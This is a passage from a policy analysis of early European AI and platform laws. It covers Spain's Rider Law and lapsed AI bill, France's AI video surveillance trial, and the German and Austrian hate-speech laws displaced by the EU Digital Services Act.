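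Another provision applies well beyond delivery work. It gives works councils, the employees' elected representatives, the right to know the "parameters, rules and instructions on which the algorithms or artificial intelligence systems are based". The right covers systems that affect decisions on working conditions or on getting and keeping a job, including profiling. The quoted wording comes from the preamble of Spain's later AI bill, Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), which closely repeats the 2021 text. A supermarket chain that uses software to draw up shifts must tell its works council which factors the software uses.

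The company has to inform the works council but does not have to consult it or get its consent, and it does not have to inform individual workers directly. Only employees elect works councils, so a delivery app that kept its couriers self-employed had no courier representatives to inform. The right was therefore weakest in the industry that prompted the law. Glovo, the best-known case, announced only in December 2024 that it would start hiring its couriers as employees.

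Most assessments of the law concern employment status. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores platforms on working conditions, called couriers' move to employment a long wait and judged progress in protecting platform workers insufficient. RIAL, a network of labour ministries in the Americas, credits the law with recognising rights and deterring abuse, but lists subcontracting, hybrid models, uneven compliance and informal work as unsolved problems. Diario de León's *5 años de la Ley Rider* (2026) reports that on the law's fifth anniversary the Labour Ministry called it indispensable, while couriers called it inefficient.

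There is much less evidence on works councils' right to information about algorithms. Companies do not have to file this information with any authority, so there is no official record of how often works councils receive it or whether they can use it. One early example is Just Eat, a delivery company that employed its couriers and signed an agreement with the two largest unions in December 2021 that set up a joint committee on its algorithm. Just Eat is only one company and had already accepted the employment model, so its example is weak evidence about the rest of the economy.

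### The Platform Work Directive

The EU followed in October 2024 with Directive (EU) 2024/2831 on platform work. RIAL reports that the Rider Law served as inspiration for it and that Spain played an important role in the three years of negotiations. PwC's *Se ha publicado la directiva de trabajadores de plataformas* (2024) points out that both laws combine the same two subjects, employment status and algorithms at work, although the directive's scope is narrower on algorithms. Parliament adopted the text in April 2024 and corrected it that September, according to Consejo de la Unión Europea's *Propuesta de Directiva del Parlamento Europeo y del Consejo* (2024). The main differences are these:

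| | Rider Law's algorithm right | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Any employer whose staff have elected representatives | Digital labour platforms only |
| Who receives the information | The works council | Each worker, including the self-employed, and their representatives; authorities on request |
| What they receive | Parameters, rules and instructions | Also the data collected, the weight of the main parameters, and the grounds for closing an account or refusing pay |
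| Limits on data | None | Platforms may not process data on, for example, emotions or private conversations |
| Human control | None | A person must take any decision to suspend or close an account |
| Challenging a decision | None | Written reasons for serious decisions, and a right to a review with an answer within two weeks |
| Expert help | None | Representatives may use an expert, at the platform's cost if it has more than 250 workers in the country |

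The Spanish right applies to companies outside the directive's scope, such as banks and supermarkets, but not to self-employed platform workers, such as freelance translators, whom the directive does cover. The directive sets a minimum, so Spain can keep its wider rule and only has to add what is missing for platforms.

The Rider Law is also compatible with the AI Act, which lets member states give workers more protection than the Act does. The Act's own duty is narrower. It requires employers to tell workers and their representatives that the workers will be subject to a high-risk system, but it does not give works councils a general right to know the system's parameters. The Omnibus moved the start of that duty to December 2027, more than six years after the Spanish duty began. Spain's AI bill would have left labour law and the powers of the Labour Inspectorate unchanged.

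To carry out the directive, Spain had to extend its presumption of employment beyond delivery and write rules on data, human decisions and individual review, none of which are in the Rider Law. Eurofound (2026), the EU's agency for research on working conditions, reports that the planned law would extend the presumption to all platforms operating in Spain, including those for care, domestic work and online freelancing. Garcia (2026), in *Public consultation on the transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*, adds that the law would strengthen the rules on transparency and human oversight. The government also wanted to align the law with a new International Labour Organization convention on platform work.

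Spain's labour ministry started late, consulting the public from 31 July to 14 August 2026 for a deadline of 2 December. Eurofound describes the ministry's document as a draft bill, but its title, *Consulta pública previa sobre el anteproyecto de ley*, refers to a prior consultation, which Spanish law requires before the government drafts a bill. If the title is accurate, Spain was still at the first formal step four months before the deadline. Parliament was then dissolved for an election on 29 November.

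Spain missed the deadline. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws by 1 December, and warn that the other states risk fines. The delay matters most to workers outside delivery. Until Spain legislates, a cleaner who works through an app in Madrid cannot simply sue the platform for a human review.

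Spain legislated early on one subject, but it has not always implemented EU law on time. It had until August 2022 to write an EU directive on transparent and predictable working conditions into national law. The cabinet only took up a decree to comply with the directive in September 2026, and some measures still needed a statute, Olías (2026) reported in *El Gobierno obligará desde el martes a dar más datos*.

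### A supervisor and a sandbox before the AI Act

In June 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal, the Spanish government and the European Commission presented a plan to test it in Spain. Royal Decree 729/2023, of 22 August, approved the statute of the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA), the first national AI supervisor in the EU. Royal Decree 817/2023, of 8 November, created a regulatory sandbox. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024.

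Spain's sandbox asked volunteers to follow rules that did not yet bind anyone, whereas many sandboxes, including Utah's pilots, relax rules for the firms inside them. Companies with a presence in Spain responded to a ministry call by applying with an AI system. Those accepted had to apply the draft Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and security. They then assessed their own compliance and reported on it, and officials and advisers answered questions throughout.

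The ministry chose twelve projects in April 2025, nearly a year and a half after the decree. By the end of that year, AESIA had published sixteen guides that drew on the programme. Most of them each covered a single requirement, and the set included checklists. The guides had some practical value because Europe's standards bodies were so late. A company could read AESIA's advice on adequate logging long before any official standard was available. But the guides are not binding, and a company that follows one may have to redo its paperwork when the standard arrives.

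In *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026), the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital calls the sandbox experience satisfactory and says that Spain got ahead of the European obligation. The ministry organised the sandbox, so its judgement is not independent, and twelve volunteers are too few to show what compliance costs an ordinary firm.

Because the decree was based on the proposed Act, some of its definitions soon went out of date. It limited AI to systems that use machine learning or approaches based on logic and knowledge, whereas the final Act's definition names no techniques. It also defined "foundation models", which the final Act replaced with "general-purpose AI models", and called the organisation that uses a system its "user", where the Act uses "deployer". The requirements changed less, so a participant's technical work remained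 mostly useful even if the participant had to check again whether and how the Act covered its system.

The drafters planned for the AI Act's arrival. The decree's title refers to the "proposal" for a regulation, and its sunset clause limited it to at most 36 months, or until the AI Act applied in Spain. A conflict with EU law was unlikely because the measure was voluntary and temporary, and the Wallonia judgment is lenient towards temporary measures.

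Spain's AI bill would have repealed the sandbox decree and made AESIA responsible for the sandbox that the EU AI Act requires in every member state. Other supervisors could have opened sandboxes in their own sectors, and authorities that protect fundamental rights would have taken part where relevant. The decree's 36-month term ended in November 2026, after the election had stopped the bill, so Spain has to set up the new sandbox by August 2027 without the bill's provisions.

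AESIA has needed more changes than the sandbox. The 2023 decree attached it to the ministry that promotes AI in Spain, which raised the same doubts about independence as Italy's two agencies. The bill gave the government six months to propose a new legal form for AESIA that would ban outside instructions, set fixed terms for managers, limit the grounds for dismissing them and provide sufficient resources. Until the new form was in place, AESIA would not have supervised high-risk AI used to influence elections, but it could have started at once on hiring software, AI in education and AI labels. The drafters apparently considered the existing agency independent enough for those areas but not for elections. That is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, whose independence rule covers all national authorities.

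The bill also divided supervision among several bodies. The data protection agency would have overseen border control and much of biometrics. The judiciary's governing council would have covered the courts and police, and the central bank most credit scoring. The text gives AESIA less power than the "arbiter" role described in slides from La Moncloa (2026), the prime minister's office. AESIA would chair a joint committee of supervisors, but the committee's decisions would not bind the judicial council or independent authorities. AESIA would take over from a product-safety regulator only if the regulator reported that it lacked the means to do the work.

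### The bill on AI governance and labels

The cabinet approved a first draft of the AI law in March 2025 and a revised bill on 26 May 2026. Congress, the lower house, published the bill on 12 June and set 30 June as the deadline for amendments. On 27 July a federation of disability organisations was still asking parties to amend it, according to Discapnet's *El CERMI reclama que la futura ley de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Parliament was then dissolved for the election. Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026) counted 89 government bills that lapsed as a result, which the next parliament will debate only if somebody reintroduces them. The AI bill was almost certainly one of them, because in July it still had to pass both chambers.

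News coverage in 2025 often connected the labelling duty with fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The 2026 text reserves that maximum for practices that the AI Act prohibits. The caps for other breaches are lower, and several are below the Act's own. For large companies, the higher of the two figures applies:

| Breach | Spanish bill | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% | €35 million or 7% |
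| Missing labels or AI disclosure | €7.5 million or 1% | €15 million or 3% |
| Most duties for high-risk systems | €7.5 million or 1% | €15 million or 3% |
| Misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Incomplete information to authorities | €500,000 or 0.5% | €7.5 million or 1% |

A company that admitted a breach and paid early could have halved its fine. Public bodies would have faced warnings and corrective orders but no fines, which the AI Act allows. According to its preamble, the bill's limits fit Article 99 of the Act. That is debatable for labels, because a national cap at half the European amount could make breaking the labelling duty cheaper in Spain than elsewhere. But Article 99 can also be read as setting only maximum fines and letting states set lower limits for less serious offences.

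The bill creates no separate Spanish label, such as the letters that Italy wanted on broadcasts. The labelling duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires, among other things, telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and disclosing that AI wrote certain texts on matters of public interest. Articles 17 and 21 of the bill only penalise breaches of Article 50, so the bill does not re-enact EU rules.

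The government's documents conflict on whether the bill goes further than the Act. The preamble says the bill adds no requirements beyond those in European law, but the ministry's press release describes the chapter on the central state's own use of AI as a Spanish contribution that does not come from the Act. Under that chapter, every state body would appoint an AI delegate, and the government would keep an inventory of AI systems used in administrative procedures, whether or not they are high-risk. The inventory would leave out defence, cybersecurity and fraud detection, among other things, so it would omit some of the systems citizens might most want to know about.

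Both descriptions can be right, because the bill adds duties only for the state and, for private companies, only enforces the AI Act. Requiring a ministry to list its own software does not stop anyone from selling AI in Spain, so the chapter hardly affects the single market that the Act protects.

This also gave the Commission less to object to than in Italy, since a bill that only enforced the Act would not need the TRIS notification that led to the Commission's criticism of the Italian text. The Spanish bill's main risk was falling behind the EU's changes, rather than adding too much as the Italian one had risked doing.

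Spain had pushed for the EU's new bans on AI that produces sexual deepfakes, and the ministry's May press release presents them as a Spanish initiative that adds to the eight existing prohibitions. But Article 14 of the bill, which defines the offence for prohibited practices, lists only the original eight. Another article would have let the cabinet choose a supervisor for any new ban, but not create the missing offence, because Spanish law requires a statute to define offences and penalties. The bill's definitions are less likely to become outdated, since it refers to the AI Act's list instead of copying it. A government that reintroduces the bill will need to update Article 14 first.

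Article 50 already applies directly in Spain, so the labelling duty does not depend on the bill. But because the bill lapsed, AESIA has no power to fine companies that ignore the duty.

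## France's trial of AI video surveillance for the 2024 Olympics

Law 2023-380 of 19 May 2023, which prepared France for the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games, let the authorities analyse security camera images with AI until 31 March 2025. Parliament has since moved the end date twice, and it is now the end of 2030, whereas Spain's sandbox decree expired on schedule in November 2026. The EU was still negotiating the AI Act when the French law passed, and Bokszczanin-Gołaś cites the law as an example of France's preference for targeted national laws alongside the Act.

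### What the law allowed

The software analyses live camera images and alerts a human operator when it detects an event on a fixed list. The argument for it is that nobody can watch all the images. SNCF, the national railway, has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen operators, according to the official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). Nice, Marseille and other cities had bought similar systems before 2023, although their legality was in doubt. In July 2022, CNIL, the data protection authority, said that such software needed a specific law with strict limits on its use, according to a later Assemblée nationale report.

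Article 10 of the 2023 law allowed the authorities to use the software only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events whose size or circumstances exposed them to a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. It could run at and around the venues and on the public transport that served them. A government decree of August 2023 listed eight things it could look for: abandoned objects, weapons, fires, a person on the ground after a fall, crowd surges, excessive crowd density, movement in the wrong direction, and entry into a closed area.

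The law banned facial recognition, biometric identification and any processing of biometric data. The software could not connect automatically to other databases, and an alert could not by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual.

The government had to authorise AI video surveillance by decree after consulting CNIL, and the interior ministry chose the suppliers in a national tender. The prefect, who represents the state in each département, then had to issue a reasoned authorisation for each event, which lasted at most a month and was renewable. More than sixty members of parliament challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes before they take effect. The Council's decision, *Loi relative aux jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques de 2024* (2023), upheld the trial in May 2023 with reservations, which are binding instructions on how to interpret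 a law. One required prefects to end an authorisation as soon as the conditions for it no longer held.

### How it fits the AI Act

Article 10 closely resembles the Commission's 2021 proposal for high-risk systems. The article requires representative training data, automatic logs, human oversight, risk management and a way to stop the software at any time.

The final AI Act probably does not require any of this for the French software. Its ban on real-time biometric identification by police covers systems that compare people with a reference database, and the French law forbids such systems too. The high-risk list in Annex III includes systems that identify people remotely, sort them by sensitive characteristics or infer their emotions, and police systems that, for example, assess a person's risk of offending. Software that spots an abandoned bag or measures the density of a crowd does none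 of these things. France therefore demands more than the Act does, but mainly from the police and a few public services. As a result, Article 10 hardly affects the single market, and the same is true of Spain's planned inventory of state AI systems.

The definition of biometric data is less settled. EU data protection law limits the term to data that allow or confirm the unique identification of a person, and the French ban relies on that meaning. La Quadrature du Net (2023), a digital rights group, argued in a brief to parliament that analysing bodies and behaviour in public counts as biometric processing and requires strict proof of necessity. The AI Act, adopted a year after the French law, supports the group's argument by leaving unique identification out of its definition. However, under one of the Act's recitals, the term should be read in the light of data protection law. Even under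 a wider definition, the software would probably not be high-risk, because the Act's biometric categories depend on a system's purpose.

If a court did classify it as high-risk, the Act's grace period for older systems used by public authorities would run out in August 2030, almost five months before the French trial ends.

### What the evaluation found

The law required the government to give parliament an evaluation before the trial ended. *Amendement N° CL201* (Belluco, Regol and colleagues, 2023) added a requirement to publish the evaluation online. The evaluation committee had thirteen seats for independent members: four members of parliament, two data protection specialists, two technology specialists, four civil liberties specialists, and the mayor of a town outside the trial. Another ten seats went to the police, transport operators and other interested services.

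The Paris police, SNCF, RATP (which runs the Paris metro) and the city of Cannes tested the software. Each sent the committee figures and a report after its tests. Committee members also visited control rooms, questioned operators and suppliers, and commissioned a survey of public opinion. Cannes, the only municipality to take part, used software from Videtics. The other three used a product from Wintics, so the results are mostly about Wintics's software.

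The timetable was short. The first calibration test took place at a Depeche Mode concert in Paris on 3 March 2024, which left about four months before the Games. The committee settled its list of indicators on 25 July 2024, the day before the opening ceremony, and its evaluation covered about nine months. It rated technical performance and usefulness separately:

| Event | Technical performance | Usefulness to operators |
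|---|---|---|
| Entry into a closed area | Broadly satisfactory | Clearest |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Broadly satisfactory | Clearest |
| Excessive crowd density | Broadly satisfactory | Limited so far |
| Crowd surges | Uncertain | Limited so far |
| Abandoned objects | Uneven | Limited so far |
| Firearms | Uneven | – |
| Fires | Very unsatisfactory | Limited to very uncertain |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Very unsatisfactory | Very uncertain |

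Crowd density shows why the committee needed both ratings. The software measured density fairly well, but an alert has little value if officers at the scene can already see the crowd. The two weakest functions were detecting fires and falls, where a quick alert could save a life.

The ratings have a weak statistical basis. Operators can count false alarms, but counting the events the software missed would require someone to watch all the footage. The committee found it difficult to measure missed events, and sometimes even to tell a correct alert from a false one. Results also depended on how well users had calibrated each camera, and differed between the programming stage and real conditions. Operators could not see on screen what had triggered an alert.

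The software led to very few police or security interventions, and it was less useful during the Olympics than at ordinary matches and concerts. The Games had so many police, soldiers, security guards and volunteers that automatic detection mattered less, and the Paris police chose a fairly limited deployment because they lacked the means and experience for a larger one. By contrast, repeated use at the Stade de France and in Cannes gave the teams time to adapt the software. Dumortier (2026), a legal adviser to France's national human rights commission, notes that both parliamentary reports and the committee concluded that the software had not contributed significantly to the Games' security.

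One of the law's safeguards made the trial less informative. Users could run the software only to protect a qualifying event, so they could not adjust it at the site beforehand, which hurt some early tests. A looser law would have produced better evidence about performance, but also more surveillance.

The committee concluded that the trial in its existing form did not infringe civil liberties in design or practice, but that the public had received too little information. It declined to recommend ending the system, extending it or making it permanent, a choice it considered political.

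### Three attempts to extend the trial

Parliament first tried to extend the trial before it expired. The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative au renforcement de la sûreté dans les transports* (2025), a transport security bill that the lower house passed in its final vote on 18 March 2025, would have continued it until March 2027. The trial lapsed on 31 March, and on 24 April the Constitutional Council struck out the extension without ruling on the merits of the cameras. Article 45 of the French Constitution requires an amendment to have at least an indirect link with the original bill, and the Council found none, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) explains in a submission on a later law.

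The second attempt succeeded through the text on the 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps, which the Sénat, the upper house, adopted on 5 February 2026. By then, the trial had been without a legal basis for more than ten months. The text replaced the expired date with 31 December 2027, required staff training to cover civil liberties and ethics, let some municipal camera staff see alerts under police supervision, and called for a new independent evaluation by 30 September 2027.

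The new end date fell more than two years before the 2030 Games, the event that the law was about. In committee, the Assemblée nationale's rapporteur acknowledged this but wanted more time for testing because the preparation for 2024 had been too short. *Amendement N° CL3* (Allemand, Vicot and colleagues, 2025) proposed allowing the software only while the 2030 Games were taking place, but the committee rejected it.

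A few months later, parliament extended the trial again through a public order law called RIPOST. The government had to restore the camera article by amendment in the Assemblée nationale, and Socialist members tried unsuccessfully to change the end date from 2030 back to 2027. Parliament passed the law on 21 July 2026, and the Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). The Sénat (2026) lists the camera provision under a title that refers to both extending the trial and widening its scope.

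The wider scope matters more than the date. The 2023 law allowed the software only at events. The authorities may now also use it around buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed, permanently or because of exceptional circumstances, to terrorism or serious violence. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), an authorisation can last three months and be renewed while the threat persists. The interior minister's list of eligible places was still unknown in September 2026, and the group fears that the measure could affect every French city and make the surveillance almost permanent.

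### Experiment or gradual legalisation

Supporters can point out that the 2023 law restricted a practice that had begun without clear rules. In December 2024, for example, CNIL formally ordered the interior ministry and six municipalities to correct their use of BriefCam, a program that analyses recorded footage and falls under different rules from the trial. The 2023 law also led to a published evaluation that openly reported failures, and the trial stopped when its extension was struck down in 2025.

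A Sénat inquiry in February 2025 found the results too limited to justify either keeping the software permanently or abandoning it. It saw reasons to extend the trial, including the unanimous support of the software's users. An Assemblée nationale inquiry that year also thought it premature to judge. The law set an end date for the trial but did not specify what result would end it. Withholding judgment is reasonable after nine months of tests, but it also means that a poor trial can be extended as easily as a good one.

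Critics doubted from the start that this was an experiment. The think tank Renaissance Numérique (2023) called it a "pseudo-expérimentation". In an Assemblée nationale debate recorded in *2e séance du 2 février 2026* (2026), one speaker cited the concerns of La Quadrature du Net and 37 other organisations, including Amnesty International. La Quadrature du Net calls the process a strategy of small steps, in which each extension makes the surveillance more familiar and prevents a real public debate on whether to allow it.

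The objection has limited force as an argument about the AI Act. The Act does not ban this kind of detection, so France did not act ahead of a ban. The trial may still have made it harder for the EU to add one, since the French government now has a working system to defend. Facial recognition would be a larger step, because France would need a new law to permit it and the Act would restrict how police used it.

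Events in France support the critics more clearly. More than a year before the second evaluation was due, Parliament extended the trial to 2030 and widened it, and La Quadrature du Net asks whether the evaluation committee will continue. The Assemblée nationale also passed a bill for a similar "experiment" against shoplifting, though an attempt to put the measure into the RIPOST law failed. According to La Quadrature du Net, many shops already use such software even though CNIL and the highest administrative court consider it illegal.

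RIPOST also created a three-year trial of software that looks for suspicious vehicle movements in number-plate data. The Sénat's final text limits the software to issuing alerts, bars decisions based on an alert alone and requires an evaluation for parliament, much like the 2023 camera law. But the decree that sets the search criteria will stay secret, and the public will learn only whether CNIL's opinion on it was favourable.

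## German and Austrian platform laws overtaken by the EU Digital Services Act

The French camera trial is still running and much of the AI Act does not yet apply, so it is too early to know how most of Europe's early AI laws will end. The outcome is known for two older national laws on illegal social media posts, which Germany and Austria passed before the EU adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA), a regulation on online platforms and other intermediaries. In 2024, Austria's law ended completely and Germany's almost completely.

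### What the two laws required

Germany passed its Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) in 2017, after online hate speech spiked with the arrival of more than a million refugees. The law applied to social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany. They had to offer an easy way to report posts that fell under any of 22 criminal offences, remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and usually decide on the rest within seven days. YouTube (2022) explained in a NetzDG report that a decision could take longer if, for example, it asked the uploader for a statement. Fines could reach €50 million, but only for systemic failures, not a single wrong decision, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Germany's NetzDG*, an early study of the law. Platforms did not have to search for illegal posts themselves.

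The Bundestag's *Act amending the Network Enforcement Act* (2021) added an early transparency rule for AI. Platforms had to report "the nature, broad outlines of the functioning and scope of any methods used" to automatically detect content for removal or blocking. They also had to give general information on the training data, on how they checked the results, and on how far they helped researchers evaluate the tools. The German wording, in a committee paper of the Bundestag (2021), includes the word *gegebenenfalls* ("where applicable"), so the rule did not oblige platforms to use automated detection. The act also gave users two weeks to appeal against a decision on a reported post, and someone who had not made the original decision had to review it.

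Germany notified this amendment under the TRIS procedure on 26 January 2021, six weeks after the Commission had proposed the DSA. The European Commission (2021) replied with comments on 27 April. The amendment was law by June, so the procedure's twelve-month block evidently did not apply.

Austria's Communication Platforms Act (KoPl-G) took effect on 1 January 2021. It covered foreign and domestic platforms, unless they had both fewer than 100,000 registered users and less than €500,000 of turnover in Austria. Platforms had to handle complaints, review their own decisions on request, publish reports, and appoint a responsible person who spoke enough German to deal with the authorities. Fines could reach €10 million, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that a member state may not subject a communication platform* (2023). A speaker in a debate in the Nationalrat (2023), Austria's lower house, said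 that Austria had agreed the law with the Commission even though the DSA was already in preparation.

### The country-of-origin rule

Google, Meta and TikTok provide their European services through companies in Ireland. Under the EU's e-commerce directive of 2000, an online service is subject to the law of the member state where its provider is established, and other states generally may not restrict it. Article 3(4) lets another state act against "a given information society service" that harms, or seriously threatens, certain public interests, including the fight against incitement to hatred. The measure must be necessary and proportionate. Except in urgent cases, the state must also ask the home state to act first, and notify both the home state and the Commission.

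The three companies asked KommAustria, the Austrian communications regulator, to declare that the KoPl-G did not apply to them. It refused in spring 2021, and a lower court upheld its decisions. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court then asked the Court of Justice whether a law covering a whole category of services could rely on the exception.

In *Google Ireland and Others* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the exception in Article 3(4) does not cover general laws like Austria's. The singular "service" and the adjective "given" in the article's wording point to an individual service. Austria could also ask Ireland to deal with a provider only if it could identify that provider, which is impossible or excessively difficult when a law applies to every present and future platform. Szpunar (2023) had also noted in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that notifying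 general laws under the exception would duplicate the TRIS procedure, which already covers them.

The Court's broadest argument concerned the directive's purpose. If every member state could impose general duties on foreign services, a platform in Ireland would have to comply with Irish law and potentially the laws of all the other states. The directive was meant to remove such obstacles. Austria could not save its law by showing how harmful the posts were, because the directive's exception does not cover general laws. Courts therefore do not need to ask whether such a law is necessary.

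The Commission had made much the same argument to the Court. If the Austrian speaker's account is right, the Commission had accepted the law politically and later argued for a reading of the directive that made the law unenforceable against the largest platforms. An informal understanding with Brussels therefore gives little legal protection to a government that legislates early.

The ruling left Austria free to regulate platforms established in Austria, but the companies the country most wanted to reach were in Ireland. NetzDG had the same weakness, since it also placed general duties on foreign companies. The German parliament had partly allowed for this in 2021 by changing the rules for certain illegal videos on video-sharing platforms established in other member states, so that the main duties applied only after an individual order that followed the exception's procedure.

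The judgment came on 9 November 2023, almost three years after the KoPl-G took effect. The DSA had applied to the largest platforms since August and would apply to the rest a hundred days later, so the ruling matters more for future national laws than for the KoPl-G.

### What the DSA kept and what it dropped

NetzDG's main duties had applied for almost three years when the Commission proposed the DSA. The two laws have a lot in common, but this does not prove that the EU's drafters copied any particular rule.

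| Subject | National laws | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Large platforms need a reporting channel | All hosting services need one |
| Deadline | Germany: 24 hours for obviously illegal posts, usually seven days for others | No fixed number of hours or days |
| Posts covered | Germany: 22 criminal offences | Anything illegal under EU or national law |
| Appeals | Germany: two weeks to appeal | At least six months to complain to the platform |
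| Disputes | Germany: voluntary arbitration | Certified bodies, whose decisions are not binding |
| Automated detection | Germany: report on how it works, training data and checks | Report on purposes, accuracy, possible error rates and safeguards |
| Supervision | The state where the users are | The provider's home state, with the Commission for the largest platforms |

The EU kept most of the German and Austrian procedures but dropped the deadlines and national supervision of foreign platforms. The DSA requires platforms to report error rates for automated detection, which the German clause did not, but it omits the German requirement for general information on training data. A German authority can still order an Irish platform to act against a specific illegal post, because such an order applies to one case and is not a general rule.

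### Two repeals

Austria repealed its 2020 *Kommunikationsplattformen-Gesetz* (KoPl-G), which went out of force on 16 February 2024, the day before the DSA began to apply in full. Explanatory notes published by the Austrian Parliament stated that the KoPl-G would no longer be applicable once the DSA applied. KommAustria, which had enforced the KoPl-G, became the national coordinator for the DSA.

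Germany adapted its law to the DSA almost three months late. According to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2022/2065* (2024), the government's bill to carry out the DSA, full harmonisation meant that Germany had to adapt or repeal its own rules on matters the DSA covered. The Bundestag (2024) passed the bill on 21 March, and it took effect on 14 May. Until then, NetzDG's central duties were still in the statute book although the DSA had displaced them, and no German law named an authority to enforce the DSA.

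A small part of NetzDG survives. The contents page of Lexmea's *Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz* lists Sections 2 to 3f, which contained the complaint, reporting and appeal rules, as deleted. The main remaining duty is to name an agent in Germany who can receive legal documents, and it applies only to networks whose home country is not another EU member state. Breaking it carries a fine of up to €500,000. The 2024 law also had to repair a copyright statute that relied on NetzDG's rules for recognising arbitration bodies.

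Germany moved supervision from the Federal Office of Justice to the Federal Network Agency, although the Office of Justice kept the fine proceedings it had already begun. The ministries could agree to transfer posts between the two, so some expertise may also have moved. The bill estimated that the Network Agency needed about 77 posts for its specialist work alone. The federal police expected reports of suspected crimes to rise from about 6,000 to about 720,000 a year, because the DSA covers far more services. Early experience with NetzDG was of limited help in preparing for that volume.

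### Compliance work

According to the German bill, replacing NetzDG would not reduce companies' actual workload in the area that law had covered, which suggests that much of the work carried over. A platform that had built a complaint form, hired reviewers, explained its decisions to users and set up appeals could adapt all of this to the DSA.

Other work was specific to the national laws. Twitter showed users with a German internet address a separate reporting option for NetzDG, then asked them to choose the section of the criminal code that the post violated. Platforms also had to count how many posts they removed within 24 hours, 48 hours and a week, which the DSA does not require. In Austria, three companies spent more than two years in litigation over a law that lasted only three years. The bill gives no cost for any of this, and it leaves out possible extra costs from the DSA because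 the DSA's duties come from EU law.

Users lost some protection when the DSA replaced NetzDG. Human x AI Europe's *Germany's NetzDG* (2026), an article from a conference organiser, reports that HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse, regretted the loss of the 24-hour rule but welcomed the coverage of smaller platforms and networks such as LinkedIn. In *1 Jahr DSA* (2025), HateAid complains that illegal posts often stay online too long, or permanently, even after users report them. HateAid campaigns on this subject and sampled only 231 posts in a year, so its findings do not show whether removal was faster under NetzDG.

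### Effects on hate speech and hate crime

NetzDG's effects could be measured partly because Austria had no such law until 2021. In *Combating Online Hate Speech*, Andres and Slivko (2021) compared Twitter users in Germany with users elsewhere, mainly in Austria. They randomly sampled followers of two right-wing populist parties, the AfD in Germany and the FPÖ in Austria, and could establish the location of 1,337 of them. They scored these users' tweets with Perspective, a Google machine-learning tool. In tweets about migration, the intensity of hateful language in Germany fell by about 2 percentage points relative to the comparison group, or 6–10% of a standard deviation. The number of original hateful tweets fell by 10%, or about one fewer insulting tweet per user every two months.

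Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, compared users within Germany, using the same tool on tweets that contained the word "refugee". Tweets by the quarter of users who had been most toxic before the law became 19% less toxic relative to those of other users. For AfD followers the drop was about 5%. The smaller figure is probably more reliable, because people chosen for their extreme tweets tend to move back towards the average anyway, which may account for part of the 19%. The researchers could only collect tweets that were still online, so they could not tell whether the declines came from deletion or from users restraining themselves. For tweets about other subjects, they found a decline similar to the one in refugee tweets, whereas Andres and Slivko found no effect.

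The second study also looked at crime, using records of 10,080 anti-refugee incidents. As expected, the law seemed to help more in towns with more AfD followers on Facebook, but the difference was small. One standard deviation more followers per resident was associated with a 1% larger reduction in incidents. A separate comparison with 21 other countries suggested about 250 fewer hate crimes of all kinds a year in Germany. The effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, and attitudes to refugees did not improve, so the researchers infer that the law made attacks harder to coordinate online. They argue that their results do not settle whether the law was worth having, because they could not measure whether it harmed free speech.

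### Excessive removal

Critics expected platforms to delete too much, since they could be punished for leaving illegal posts up but not for removing legal ones. Alkiviadou (2025) similarly argues in *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights* that both NetzDG and the DSA endanger freedom of expression by handing decisions about speech to platforms.

The early figures do not show mass deletion. According to Human x AI Europe, the Counter Extremism Project study found that Facebook removed 21.2% of reported posts and Twitter 10.8%. Low rates do not prove that the removals were correct, and the German government lacked the data to judge the quality of decisions in its 2020 evaluation. By September 2021 only one fine had become final, €5 million against Facebook for a faulty report, so the threat of a €50 million fine may have mattered less than critics feared.

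Some critics cite a finding that 87.5% to 99.7% of removed content was legal. Human x AI Europe points out that this figure covers posts that platforms removed under their own rules, which may ban legal speech, and not specifically posts reported under NetzDG. The article also describes a 2025 Chapman University study arguing that the law pushed anti-immigration talk into private messaging. The odds of supporting the AfD were about four times as high among Telegram users as among users of moderated public platforms. This is a correlation, and AfD supporters may have preferred Telegram for other reasons.

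### What carries over to AI laws

The country-of-origin rule applies to AI services too. If a member state required chatbots to remind users every hour that they are talking to a machine, it could not impose this as a general requirement on an operator based in Ireland, even if the AI Act allowed it. Italy's requirement of parental consent for children under fourteen would face the same objection if courts read it as a general age check on foreign chatbots. Spain's works-council right and France's camera law are much safer because they bind domestic employers and public authorities.

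The evidence on NetzDG's effects is harder to apply to AI laws. Researchers could measure those effects because tweets are public, whereas rejected job applicants usually cannot see how software scored them or compare their scores with other people's. NetzDG also mostly enforced existing criminal law. Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, recommend this approach, along with clear and narrow rules that limit compliance costs. Many AI laws cannot rely on existing law in this way because they create new duties, such as risk assessments.

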